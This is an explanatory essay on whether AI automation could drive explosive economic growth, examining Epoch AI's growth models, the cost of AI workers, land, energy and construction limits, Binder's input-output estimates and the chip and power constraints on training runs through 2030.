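# Hardware, energy and capital limits on AI-driven growth: Epoch AI's findings and economists' objections

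## Why would AI that replaces human labour speed up growth?

Explosive growth means that gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, rises by 30% or more in a single year. It now rises by about 3% a year. Some researchers think AI that can do most human jobs could cause explosive growth, while many economists expect far less. Much of the disagreement is about the hardware AI needs. AI runs on chips, chips need electricity and buildings, and somebody has to pay for all of it in advance. How fast AI could expand the economy therefore depends on how fast it could expand the hardware it runs on.

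Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, has worked on this question since 2023. It keeps public databases on AI chips, data centres and models, and began in 2021 as a group of volunteers, according to its *Making sense of AI*. Its donor list shows $22.7 million in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy.

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), also supported by Open Philanthropy, reviewed three arguments for explosive growth and nine against it. It counts a year as explosive only if output exceeds its highest previous level by 30%, so a quick recovery from a disaster does not qualify. Fortune reported that Erdil and Besiroglu have since left Epoch to found Mechanize with their former colleague Matthew Barnett. The company sells simulated workplaces to AI labs for training their models, and its aim, according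 to *Announcing Mechanize Inc* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), is to automate the whole economy. Erdil and Besiroglu now have a commercial stake in the outcome, though The Decoder reported that they thought AI able to do any computer-based job was 20 to 30 years away.

### The input that investment cannot buy

An accumulable input to production is one that an economy can get more of by investing its output. Machines are accumulable because a country that invests more of this year's output has more machines next year. Labour is not accumulable, because firms can train the workers they have but cannot produce new ones, and people in rich countries do not respond to higher incomes by having larger families.

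Tom Davidson argued in Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, a 2021 forerunner of the review, that for most of the last 10,000 years labour could be accumulated. More output fed more people, who had more ideas, and better ideas raised output, so growth sped up. In the late 19th century, families began to shrink as countries grew richer, a shift known as the demographic transition. Extra output no longer produced extra people, and growth in the leading economies settled at a steady rate.

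AI that could do a worker's whole job would restore the old link by another route, since a firm that wanted more labour could buy more chips. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, a later essay for Epoch, call this the one lesson to take from the literature on explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu use the same argument to respond to the observation that electricity, cars and computers never pushed growth in rich countries above its usual 2% or so per person. They reply that those inventions made each worker more productive but did not make it possible to manufacture more workers.

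The historical evidence for this argument is weaker than its logic. Output figures for the distant past are poor, and some economists think that institutions such as property rights explain growth better than population does. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this should lower confidence somewhat. They still consider the argument moderately strong, partly because the same theory accounts for the slowdown that followed the fall in birth rates.

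### When growth feeds on itself

Returns to scale measure how much output rises when all inputs rise in the same proportion. A country that doubled every factory, machine and worker should be able to double its output by running a second copy of itself, which economists call constant returns. Ideas can raise returns above that level, because the second factory can reuse the first one's blueprints.

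Erdil and Besiroglu turn this into a condition that depends on two numbers, d and r. The first is the returns to scale on accumulable inputs, meaning that a 1% increase in all of those inputs raises output by d%. The second is the return to research, meaning that a 1% increase in research spending eventually raises productivity by r%. They set r at 0.32, an estimate for the US economy from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020). This is well below 1 because each advance takes more effort than the last, as the title suggests.

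Suppose that output rises by 1% and the economy keeps investing the same share of it. Research spending rises by 1%, which eventually adds r per cent to output. The stock of accumulable inputs also rises by 1%, which adds d per cent. Together they raise output by a further r + d per cent. If r + d is less than 1, each round of increases is smaller than the last and the process dies away. If it equals 1, growth continues at a constant rate. If it is greater than 1, each round is larger than the last and growth accelerates.

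With r at 0.32, growth accelerates only if d, the combined weight of the inputs that can be accumulated, exceeds 0.68. The review gives labour a weight of 0.7 in production and capital a weight of 0.3. Only capital can be accumulated today, so d is 0.3 and the sum of r and d is 0.62. If AI made labour accumulable too, d would rise to 1 and the sum to 1.32. Growth would still accelerate if inputs that nobody can accumulate, such as land, had a weight of almost a third.

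In the exact version, the growth rate of output Y is at least proportional to Y raised to the power (r + d − 1)/(1/φ + d), where φ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The denominator is always positive, so the growth rate rises with output if r + d is greater than 1. Output in the model then becomes infinite within a finite time, which is impossible in a real economy. The result therefore supports the claim that growth would accelerate, but it doesn't establish how soon growth would reach 30% a year or whether some new shortage would stop the acceleration first. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that the acceleration might be short and might end below their threshold.

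### What an AI worker costs

Their other main argument does not require technological progress. If r is zero and d is 1, the sum is 1 and growth is constant, at a rate that depends on how cheaply the economy can add AI workers.

The model is a textbook one. Output depends on labour, with a weight of 0.7, and on capital, with a weight of 0.3. The economy saves a share s of its output and invests it partly in AI workers, at a cost of c dollars each, and partly in ordinary capital. Growth is fastest when 70% of the investment goes to AI workers. Erdil and Besiroglu set the general level of productivity from US figures for 2019 (about $20 trillion of output, 180 million workers and $70 trillion of capital) and arrive at

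growth per year ≈ 1262 × s ÷ c^0.7

If the price of an AI worker, c, is $15,000, annual growth is about 1.5 × s, so an economy that saves 20% of its output, a normal rate in Western countries, grows by 30% a year. At c = $150,000, growth falls to a fifth of that, 0.3 × s, and the economy would have to save all its output to grow by 30% a year.

The $15,000 figure starts from an estimate of how much computing the human brain does, counted in FLOP (one FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer). Joseph Carlsmith, in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, gave a best guess of 10^15 FLOP per second, with 10^16 towards the high end of his range. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that AI software will eventually do a person's work with as much computing as the brain uses. Nobody has shown that it will, and they say that if the brain needs 10^16 FLOP per second, explosive growth looks unlikely at 2023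 prices.

The other ingredient is the price of computing. They took Nvidia's H100, then the leading AI chip, at $30,000, added $30,000 for energy, and assumed it would run for three years at 40% of its top speed. Their $15,000 estimate is too low for two reasons. First, they assumed the H100 could perform 4,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, about twice the speed implied by Epoch AI's later chip data. Second, they divided the total cost by three years of computation, which gives the price of one year of an AI's work, whereas c in the formula is the price of building a worker who stays on. With both corrections, one H100 supplies 0.8 of a brain's computation, so a full brain takes 1.25 chips. At $60,000 a chip, c was about $75,000 in 2023.

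Chips have improved a lot since then. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023. Morgan Stanley estimates that a rack of 72 Nvidia Rubin chips, the newest hardware, costs about $7.8 million, according to Tom's Hardware. Such a rack performs about 1.2 × 10^18 8-bit operations per second, according to Nvidia's specification. At 40% of that speed, it could run 480 brains, at $16,250 each. This excludes energy and the building. Doubling the figure to cover them, as the review did for energy, gives $32,500 per brain.

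| Basis for the price | Cost of an AI worker (c) | Growth at 20% saving | Saving needed for 30% growth | Growth at 20% saving if a brain does 10^16 FLOP per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review's figure, 2023 | $15,000 | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| Corrected figure, 2023 | $75,000 | 10% | 61% | 2% |
| Rubin rack, hardware alone | $16,250 | 28% | 21% | 6% |
| Rubin rack, cost doubled for energy and building | $32,500 | 18% | 34% | 3% |

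Three years of falling chip prices have roughly offset the error, so the review's optimistic price is now close to the real price of the hardware. The brain estimate matters far more, because if it is ten times too low, none of the 2026 figures gives explosive growth at any savings rate.

The formula also assumes that AI workers last indefinitely. If chips last three years, a third of them wear out each year, which lowers growth by about 23 percentage points. At the Rubin hardware price, a 20% savings rate then produces growth of about 5% a year, and 30% growth requires a savings rate of about 37%. Erdil and Besiroglu anticipated this objection and reply that doubling the savings rate to 40% would be enough, and that East Asian countries have saved that much. At double the Rubin price, however, the required rate is 61%, which is hard to imagine.

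They also leave out the cost of robots. An industrial robot for a job such as spot welding cost around $100,000 when they wrote. If every AI worker needed one, c would rise from $15,000 to $115,000 and the economy would have to save 83% of its output. Many jobs don't need a robot, and robots should get cheaper as factories make more of them, but the calculation fits office work much better than construction or nursing.

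The model also holds the price of computing fixed, however much people buy. An economy that saves 20% of its output and puts 70% of those savings into AI workers spends 14% of its output on them. For the United States, at the size used in the model, that is $2.8 trillion a year. Epoch's figures for AI chip purchases worldwide add up to about $60 billion for the last quarter of 2025, or $240 billion at an annual rate. Buyers could not get twelve times as many chips at today's price, at least not quickly.

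Better software, however, could lower c. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming has fallen five- to tenfold a year for frontier models, much faster than chip prices have fallen. If anything like that continued after AI became able to do whole jobs, c could drop below $15,000 within a year or two, even from a high starting point. Developers could also copy their best system as often as they liked, which employers can't do with their best workers.

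Erdil and Besiroglu think there is some truth in a subtler objection about demand. When the human population doubles, output can double because twice as many people are consuming the same things. AI workers don't add consumers in this way, so the same number of people would each have to consume far more, and without new inventions they might run out of things worth buying. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that most people live far below the standard of the richest residents of their own country, and that raising everyone to that standard would multiply output many times over without new technology. This reply seems right for a first burst of growth but is less convincing for a long one.

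### How likely the review thinks it is

A third argument, to which the authors give less weight, is that a rapid wave of automation could cause a one-time rise in output large enough to push growth above 30% a year for a while, even if humans still did some tasks and this limited the gains from automating the others.

Against these they set the nine objections, and grade each by how likely it is to block explosive growth. The grades come from a fixed scale:

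| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | above 99% |
| Very likely | 90–99% |
| Likely | 66–90% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 10–33% |
| Very unlikely | 1–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | below 1% |

Five objections are rated "unlikely" to block faster growth: regulation, inputs such as land and energy that are hard to expand, slow automation, the difficulty of making AI do what people intend, and official statistics that miss the growth. The other four are rated "very unlikely" to block it: research may prove harder than expected, people may prefer goods and services from other humans, earlier technologies did not speed up growth, and physical limits may get in the way.

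Epoch AI's researchers conclude that explosive growth this century is "about as likely as not" if AI automates nearly all work. They call any probability under 20% unreasonably low and advise against high confidence either way. In the introduction to their review, they also give about even odds that widespread automation and explosive growth will both happen by 2100. This is a stronger claim because it does not assume the automation, and they say they do not argue for it in the review.

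Five obstacles are each given a 10–33% chance of blocking explosive growth, and four a 1–10% chance. If they are independent, the chance that none of them blocks it is between 9% and 57%, or about 24% using the middle of each range. Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate is higher than 24% because they think the obstacles would tend to fail together. If large numbers of AI workers turn out to be very good at solving problems, they will find ways around shortages of land or energy as well as slow research, and governments will have more to lose by holding them back. If AI workers turn out to be less useful than assumed in the models, several obstacles could hold at once. The review does not calculate how far this should move the estimate from 24% towards even odds, so the size of the adjustment is a matter of judgement.

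## Would land, energy or slow investment stop it?

Even if AI made labour as easy to expand as machinery, new factories would still need land, energy and time to build. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance that shortages of this kind block explosive growth at 10–33%. They start from a historical estimate of 40% and argue for lowering it.

The 40% comes from a version of Laplace's rule, a formula for estimating how likely an event is from how often it has happened before. They estimate that growth has sped up roughly thirtyfold, or one and a half factors of ten, since the start of farming, and they count one new bottleneck in that stretch, the point at which population stopped rising with output. If an event has happened once over a stretch of length T, the rule puts the chance of getting through a further stretch t without another at 1/(1 + t/T). Here T is 1.5, and t is 1 because going from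 3% growth to 30% is one more factor of ten. That gives a 60% chance of avoiding a new bottleneck and a 40% chance of meeting one. The estimate is fragile because it rests on a single event. With two past bottlenecks instead of one, the same rule gives a 64% chance of meeting another.

Erdil and Besiroglu give a lower estimate partly because studies of existing economies put the combined weight of labour and capital well above the 0.68 needed for growth to accelerate. To prevent this, land and other fixed inputs would have to matter far more than they seem to now. Their argument from the cost of AI workers doesn't require growth to accelerate, and it could also hold for a time.

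How much an economy depends on an input can also change. *Explosive growth from substitution*, an essay on a 2025 study of British economic history by Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, attributes much of the Industrial Revolution's growth to the economy's falling dependence on land. That supports Erdil and Besiroglu's optimism, although Britain had generations to make the change.

### How much land and energy is left

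Cities and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, so they could expand 67-fold. The review gives two inconsistent figures for energy. One compares 4.4 × 10^16 watts of sunlight with 4 × 10^13 watts of human energy use, which leaves room for a 1,100-fold increase. The other puts human use at 0.01% of sunlight, which leaves room for a 10,000-fold increase.

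The second figure is closer. About 2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight reach the Earth, the number used in *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), and humanity uses about 2 × 10^13 watts. The review's lower sunlight figure is probably a mistake, because it equals the average sunlight per square metre of the globe's surface multiplied by the area of the Earth's disc, which is only a quarter of that surface.

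But nobody could capture all that sunlight. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of essays on how fast a fully automated economy could grow, Damon Binder (2026) estimates that solar panels covering all the world's land would produce about 6 × 10^15 watts, or 300 times present energy use. Those panels would compete with farms and cities for land. Nuclear power needs much less space but adds heat that the Earth would not otherwise receive. At 100 times today's energy use, that heat would come to about 4 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, roughly the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere.

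| Limit | Room to expand | Years until full at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
| Building on all habitable land | 67 times | 16 |
| Solar panels on all land | 300 times | 22 |
| Sunlight, review's lower estimate | 1,100 times | 27 |
| All sunlight reaching the Earth | 10,000 times | 35 |

These times assume that the economy never becomes more efficient in its use of land or energy. A hundredfold expansion, the round number that Erdil and Besiroglu use, takes 17.6 years at 30% a year. Each further tenfold increase in room for growth adds less than nine years, so the error in the sunlight figure makes little difference. The limits are real but far enough away to allow a decade or two of explosive growth. This doesn't settle whether anybody could build on the land and capture the energy that quickly.

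### How much delay slows growth

In an appendix, Erdil and Besiroglu model a delay between saving and new equipment. Investment moves gradually towards the amount the economy is saving, closing the gap at a rate of h per year, so the typical delay is 1/h years. With a three-year delay, half the gap closes in about two years.

Let g be the growth rate without any delay. If capital grows steadily at a rate λ, investment must equal λ times the capital stock, and the adjustment rule then requires that λ² + hλ = gh. The positive solution is

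growth = (h/2) × (−1 + √(1 + 4g/h))

The table applies this to an economy that would grow by 30% a year if there were no delay. Its last column uses the review's price of $15,000 per AI worker, at which a 20% savings rate gives 30% growth.

| Delay (1/h) | Growth if g is 30% | g needed for 30% growth | Savings rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| 6 months | 26% | 35% | 23% |
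| 1 year | 24% | 39% | 26% |
| 3 years | 19% | 57% | 38% |
| 5 years | 16% | 75% | 50% |

Erdil and Besiroglu think the delay is probably a few years and that its effect "can be safely ignored", because they are much less sure about the savings rate and the productivity of capital. Ignoring the delay is reasonable if growth without it would be far above the threshold. In their central case, however, growth without the delay is exactly at the threshold, and a three-year delay lowers it to 19%.

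They also seem to have inverted a number. To judge when delay starts to matter, they use a constant, A, the yearly output from each dollar of capital. They set A at 2/3 and conclude that delays matter only if they are much longer than 18 months. But the growth formula from their earlier calculation gives A as 1.5 at $15,000 per AI worker, and 2/3 is 1 divided by 1.5. With A at 1.5, the 18 months becomes 8. The table above doesn't depend on this constant.

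According to Binder, most factories take one to two years to build, though Tesla finished its Shanghai plant in 168 days. Builders install materials throughout the project, so money is tied up for about half the construction time on average. A delay of six months to a year would reduce 30% growth to 24–26%, a much smaller drop than Erdil and Besiroglu's delay of a few years would cause. Chip factories and power plants can take longer, and the review leaves out the extra cost of building quickly, which Epoch AI's later GATE model includes.

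Erdil and Besiroglu cite China as evidence that capital can expand quickly. Its economy grew by about 10% a year for long periods and by about 15% at its peak, and they say that 30% annual growth requires "only" a doubling of the peak rate. But it also requires a tripling of the sustained rate, and China could buy machinery and copy designs from richer countries, which the world as a whole can't do. The economist Matt Clancy, in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, accepts such growth as a precedent but notes that few people think a sudden influx of intelligence caused it. His point bears more on whether AI would start a boom than on how fast builders could work during one. Construction in an AI boom might also be faster than it was in China, because China's supply of workers could not grow with its output.

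As a faster precedent, Davidson and Hadshar cite the production of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars, which has doubled about every two years, or grown 41% a year. But a single industry can grow that fast by drawing steel, electricity and staff from other industries, which an entire economy can't do.

### How fast could factories build more factories?

Binder's series addresses this difficulty by following the whole supply chain. Binder has a doctorate in physics and works at Coefficient Giving, which funds Epoch AI, according to Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*. He combines US input-output tables, which are government statistics on what each of 398 industries buys from the others, with figures for how much equipment each industry needs and how quickly that equipment wears out.

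An economy with one industry shows how the calculation works. Suppose that each dollar of yearly output uses up 50 cents of materials and 5 cents of worn-out equipment, and requires 80 cents' worth of equipment to produce. The remaining 45 cents can all go into new equipment, so the stock grows by 56% a year. With many industries the same accounting becomes

x = Mx + Dx + gCx

where x lists the output of every industry, M the materials they use up, D the equipment they must replace and C the equipment they need. Solving it gives the highest growth rate, g, that all the industries can sustain together, and the mix of industries that achieves it. Economists call this the von Neumann growth rate.

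Binder assumes that machines replace every worker but that production methods otherwise stay the same. He also assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and that matching a brain takes 10^15 FLOP per second, the same estimate the review uses. The table gives his results as yearly growth, with each row adding a cost to those above it.

| Costs included | Plants keep today's hours | Plants run day and night, with normal stoppages | Plants never stop |
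|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 84% | 134% | 297% |
| Robots and computing | 75% | 120% | 253% |
| Costlier mining and energy | 67% | 101% | 232% |
| Construction delays | 57% | 80% | 159% |
| Some output consumed | 26% | 38% | 77% |

If everything were reinvested, an automated economy running day and night would double in a little over a year. Buying computing and robots would barely slow growth, because one server replaces more than a hundred workers at the assumed efficiency. Even if both cost ten times as much, an economy running only today's working hours would double in about two years.

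Consumption makes the largest difference. Growth in this model is roughly proportional to the share of output that the economy reinvests, and in the last row that share is still more than half. To grow by 30% a year, the economy would have to reinvest about 55% of its output at today's working hours, 40% running day and night, or 25% if plants never stopped. At a 20% savings rate, growth would be roughly 10%, 14% or 25%, below the threshold in every case. Binder argues that competition between firms and between countries would push saving up, since whoever reinvested most would soon outgrow the rest. That could well happen in an arms race, but the input-output tables cannot support this prediction about politics.

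### Energy is the slowest part

The rates above also apply only once the economy has the fastest-growing mix of industries. To reach that mix, machinery would have to rise from about 1% of US output today to 17%, and construction from 5% to almost 20%. In the second part of the series, Binder calculates how quickly the United States could make this change without letting consumption fall.

Machinery and metal production double within months because they start so small. Electricity and other utilities are the slowest of the important industries because they are already large and need a lot of equipment per dollar of output. Energy production doubles in 4.3 years, and again in the next 2.3, if plants run day and night, half of output is invested and construction takes half a year. That is growth of about 17% a year, then 35%. If the economy invests 30% of output and construction takes a year,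 the first doubling takes 6.7 years.

Fossil fuels could not sustain this for long. About 1,500 billion barrels of recoverable oil remain, and Binder estimates that building a second copy of today's capital stock would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels. Coal is plentiful, but burning it on that scale would be disastrous for the climate. Switching entirely to solar power with four hours of battery storage, at prices projected for 2030, would cut maximum growth from 120% a year to 57%. Switching to nuclear power would cut it to 65%. The solar figure is too high, because four hours of storage would not last through the night.

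Sunlight is abundant, as Erdil and Besiroglu found, but the equipment for collecting it would be among the main limits on growth because it takes a long time to produce enough value to replace itself. In the fourth part, Binder calculates that this takes 1.6 years for today's solar generation, counting the equipment and everything that went into it, and about a month for machine-tool manufacturing.

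### Scarce metals

Metal supplies slow growth only slightly in these calculations. The fastest-growing economy consists largely of steel, and iron ore is abundant. Copper is harder to obtain because miners have already used up the richest ores. The copper content of what they dig has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5%. Binder estimates that each tonne of copper would need 1.4 times as much mining equipment in an economy twice today's size and 3.3 times as much in one ten times today's size. But mining is such a small part of the supply chain that even a twentyfold rise in the equipment needed for copper, nickel, lead and zinc would lower maximum growth only from 120% to 112% a year. Aluminium could also replace copper in most wiring.

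The calculation is less reassuring about metals that have no good substitute. Dysprosium, which is used in the strong magnets in many motors, occurs mixed with other rare earths, so miners would have to extract 50 to 100 times the weight of dysprosium they wanted. Ordinary magnets deliver about a tenth of the energy that these strong magnets do. For copper, the cost curve may not hold for ore containing less than about 0.1% of the metal, where the copper is locked inside common rock and could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy to extract. An average mining cost also can't capture an abrupt shortage of one metal. Binder says he wrote these appendices with heavy help from AI and polished them less than the main text.

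Binder's results also would not show a bottleneck in advanced chip factories. For the transition, he groups the economy into 71 industries, which puts those factories in with the rest of electronics.

Davidson and Hadshar argue that resource shortages have never capped economic growth, because people found substitutes or better ways of mining. But the economy was then growing by only a few per cent a year. Substitution would have to happen about ten times faster during explosive growth, although far more researchers, human or artificial, would be working on it.

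### Two estimates of about a year

Davidson and Hadshar also expect the first doubling of a self-reproducing robot industry to take about a year, though elsewhere in the note they say "a few years". The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. They expect AI to begin by directing human workers, which might raise physical output tenfold, before robots take over the work.

They base their preferred estimate on US manufacturing, which has $5.4 trillion of physical capital and adds $2.6 trillion of value a year (they misprint both figures as billions). These figures suggest a doubling time of two years, which they shorten to one year or less because AI could run factories better. Their second estimate starts with a $100,000 robot that does $240,000 worth of work a year and so pays for itself in five months. They lengthen this to between one and two years because building new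 factories costs much more than renting space in old ones, then shorten it again to account for cheaper labour.

The agreement with Binder is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be, because Davidson and Hadshar credit him and a colleague with suggesting the first method, and both calculations rely on US government data about the same factories. Binder's calculation is better because it includes the mines, power stations and suppliers that manufacturing depends on.

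Faster growth is possible if production methods change too. In the third part of his series, Binder estimates that an automated economy could double in four to eight months by using cheaper, shorter-lived equipment and reviving older methods that needed more workers but fewer machines. A 1947 steel mill would suit such an economy better than a modern mill. Delays in getting new equipment then matter more. Once the wait is as long as the doubling time, making the equipment more productive hardly raises growth, and raising it further requires building the equipment faster.

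Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, accepts that Binder's analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but thinks it reveals very little about how likely one is. The analysis calculates the maximum growth if machines do every job and investors put most of the output into heavy industry. Binder thinks the real dispute is over whether machines will do every job. In his view, economists who forecast a few extra points of growth are implicitly predicting that they won't. But even with full automation, people could choose to consume most of the proceeds, and growth would then be much faster than today's but still below 30%.

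## Can chip and power supply keep pace with AI through 2030?

Binder's calculations begin with an economy that machines already run. Until one exists, the AI industry is the best test of how fast AI's hardware can grow. In August 2024, Epoch AI published *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, which estimates the largest training run a company could carry out by the end of the decade. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model, as distinct from inference, which runs the finished model. The largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year.

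Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would likely be feasible by 2030. Such a run would be about 10,000 times as large as the one that produced GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and would continue the trend of fourfold annual growth for six more years. Epoch AI reached this figure by estimating how large a run each of four constraints would allow.

| Constraint | Supply for one run in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
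|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across many US sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100 equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency (delays within the computer) | – | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

### Six gigawatts for one model

The estimate of power demand starts with Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100 chips. Each chip needs about 1,700 watts, counting cooling and supporting equipment, so the cluster needed 27 megawatts (MW). A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would take 5,000 times as much computation. But Epoch AI expected chips to do four times as much computation per watt by 2030, shorter number formats to double that, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would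 need roughly 200 times as much power as Llama's, or about 6 gigawatts (GW). All the data centres in the United States were using about 20 GW on average at the time.

US data centres had about 40 GW of capacity. Growth of 15% a year, in line with forecasts by utilities and analysts, would raise this to 90 GW by 2030. Ordinary web and cloud services would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. Epoch AI guessed that the best-equipped company would control a third of that and could put 80% of its share into a single training run. The run would then have about 8 GW, slightly more than it would need.

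Small changes in these assumptions would remove the margin. If total capacity grew by 10% a year instead of 15%, AI would get 11 GW and the largest run about 3 GW. At 20% a year, AI would get about 60 GW and the largest run 15 GW. The 80% also looks high. According to *Scaling Intelligence*, a later white paper by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), AI's power use is split about equally among training, experiments and inference. If the leading company put a third of its power into the run, it would have 3.3 GW. It could use more for a few months, but only by running fewer experiments or serving fewer customers.

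Few places could supply 6 GW, so a company would probably have to split the run between sites and synchronise their copies of the model. On an 11,000 km loop of fibre linking the main US data centres, signals would take about 110 milliseconds to complete each update. That allows 240 million updates in 300 days, which is more than enough. Bandwidth is a tighter limit. With one 2024 network switch at each site, every update to a large model would take about five seconds, which would cap the run at 3 × 10^28 FLOP. Companies can raise that cap by installing more and faster switches, which would cost little compared with the chips.

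### Chips, data and delays

Epoch AI counts chips in H100 equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same total speed. The 2030 run would need almost 20 million. Epoch AI did not expect a shortage of factories to etch the circuits, because TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, used only about 5% of its capacity for that generation of chips to make H100s.

High-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging were the scarce parts of AI chip production. High-bandwidth memory consists of stacked memory chips that supply data fast enough to avoid delaying the processor. Advanced packaging joins the processor and memory into one unit, which requires complex equipment and specially trained staff. Epoch AI expected chip production to grow by 30–100% a year. On its median estimate, one company could use 100 million H100 equivalents for training by 2030. Power is the tighter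 limit because that many chips would draw about 42 GW, even if each was four times as efficient as an H100.

Data is the least certain of the four constraints. The indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly 30 times as many as the largest known training set in 2024. Developers usually enlarge a model in proportion to its data, so 30 times the data allows 900 times the computation, or up to 8 × 10^28 FLOP. Training on images and video could raise this limit about tenfold. AI-generated text could raise it further, but Epoch AI left that out of its estimate.

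Latency sets a more distant limit. Data must pass through a model's layers one after another, and processing more examples at once stops helping beyond some point, so a training run of a few months can fit only a limited number of steps.

### How the forecast has fared

Training compute has kept to the trend, as far as outsiders can tell. Epoch AI now puts growth at about fivefold a year since 2020. In mid-2026 the largest known training run was still the one for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The fourfold trend would have given about 2 × 10^26 by then. To reach 2 × 10^29 by the end of 2030, the largest run must grow another 400-fold, or about threefold a year from Grok 4's release. Developers disclose little about their newest models, so one of them may have trained a larger model since. If none has, the largest run must grow about 4.5-fold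 a year from now on.

Power has grown faster than Epoch AI assumed. It projected that US AI capacity would grow 47% a year from about 3 GW at the end of 2023, which would give 9.5 GW at the end of 2026. Outside forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5–6 GW each by then, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Together, the two would exceed the projection for the whole US, though some of their sites may be abroad. The largest campus in mid-2026, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 1.1 GW, already within the range that Epoch AI gave for 2030. By November, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee had overtaken it, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

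Epoch AI and EPRI consider more than 50 GW of AI capacity plausible in the United States by 2030, and more than 100 GW worldwide. They expect the largest training run to draw 4–16 GW. The range extends well above the original estimate of 6 GW partly because they doubt runs can keep getting longer, since a company that trains for a year falls behind on new methods. If run length grows by 10% a year instead of 20%, the 6 GW estimate rises to about 10 GW. Epoch AI got a similar figure, 9 GW, by extrapolating the growth of the largest AI supercomputers. All these figures estimate demand, and the white paper does not model in detail whether suppliers could meet it.

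Chip supply has also kept up. In Epoch AI's 2024 model, chip production grows by 30–100% a year and performance per chip by 44%, so the total computing power of new chips grows 1.9- to 2.9-fold a year. It has actually grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. The total stock of computing power has grown faster, by about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, as Emberson found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. But that rate includes the 2023 surge in sales, and the stock cannot grow faster than sales for long.

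By the end of 2025 chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents, two thirds of them in that year. If sales grow 2.5-fold in 2026, the total will reach about 53 million. A company that held a fifth of the world's chips and used a third of them for one training run would need a world total of 300 million to devote 20 million to that run. Even if worldwide spending on chips stopped growing after 2026, the total would reach about 320 million by the end of 2030, as long as each dollar bought 30% more computing power every year, roughly the historical rate. The 2024 forecast could therefore come true without any growth in spending after 2026, so its success would be weak evidence that hardware can keep expanding at today's pace.

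### Memory ran short first

Epoch AI expected power to be the tightest constraint in 2030, but in 2026 chips were scarcer. *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck* (2026) cited an analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis who said there were not enough chips to fill the data centres under construction. The price of renting an H100, a chip from 2022, had risen by about 30% in six months. All three big makers of high-bandwidth memory had sold most of their 2026 supply, and *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck* reported that demand would probably exceed supply for at least three more years. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) estimated that demand for AI output was growing much faster than the capacity to produce it.

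Some of the growth in AI memory has come from converting capacity that used to make ordinary memory. A small industry can grow very quickly by outbidding others for parts. As its share of the supply grows, there is less left to take from other buyers, and eventually any further growth requires new factories.

Suppliers have been slow to add capacity. The five largest cloud companies tripled their investment between 2024 and 2026, to more than $750 billion, while about 50 of the largest hardware makers raised theirs by only half, to less than a third of that sum. Suppliers' sold-out order books are better evidence of a shortage than this gap in investment, which exaggerates the problem. Much of the cloud companies' money buys chips, whereas a chip factory produces for many years, so suppliers need not match their customers dollar for dollar.

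TSMC's most advanced factories are running at full capacity, yet the share of its sales that it invests has fallen from about half in 2022 to a third in 2026. Its caution is reasonable, since it would be left with idle factories if demand fell. But a new factory takes two to three years to build, so one started in late 2026 will produce no chips before late 2028.

### Power takes years of planning

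Epoch AI's central estimate assumes that power supply will grow as utilities and analysts already forecast. A company that wanted much more power could get it with three to five years' notice. Gas and solar plants take less than two years to build, and transformers can take up to two years to arrive. But new US power plants have recently waited an average of five years for a grid connection, and transmission lines take about ten years. The United States has added capacity on a large scale before, gaining 250 GW of gas plants between 2000 and 2010, or 25 GW a year.

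Time is a bigger obstacle to expanding the power supply than money. Epoch AI calculated that building and running gas plants with carbon capture would add about 20% to the cost of the chips they powered. By 2030 this would rise to 40%, because chips are getting cheaper faster than they are getting more energy-efficient. Because plants take years to build, extra power in 2030 requires a commitment by 2027 at the latest, before anyone knows how much revenue the models of 2029 will bring in.

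Epoch AI leaves open whether companies will make such commitments. It estimates that the chips and buildings for the 2030 run would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and its finding covers only what companies could do if they chose to spend that much. Even willing companies can be held up by local opposition and lawsuits, which by one count blocked or delayed $156 billion of US data-centre projects in 2025.

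### Taking a larger share of existing chips

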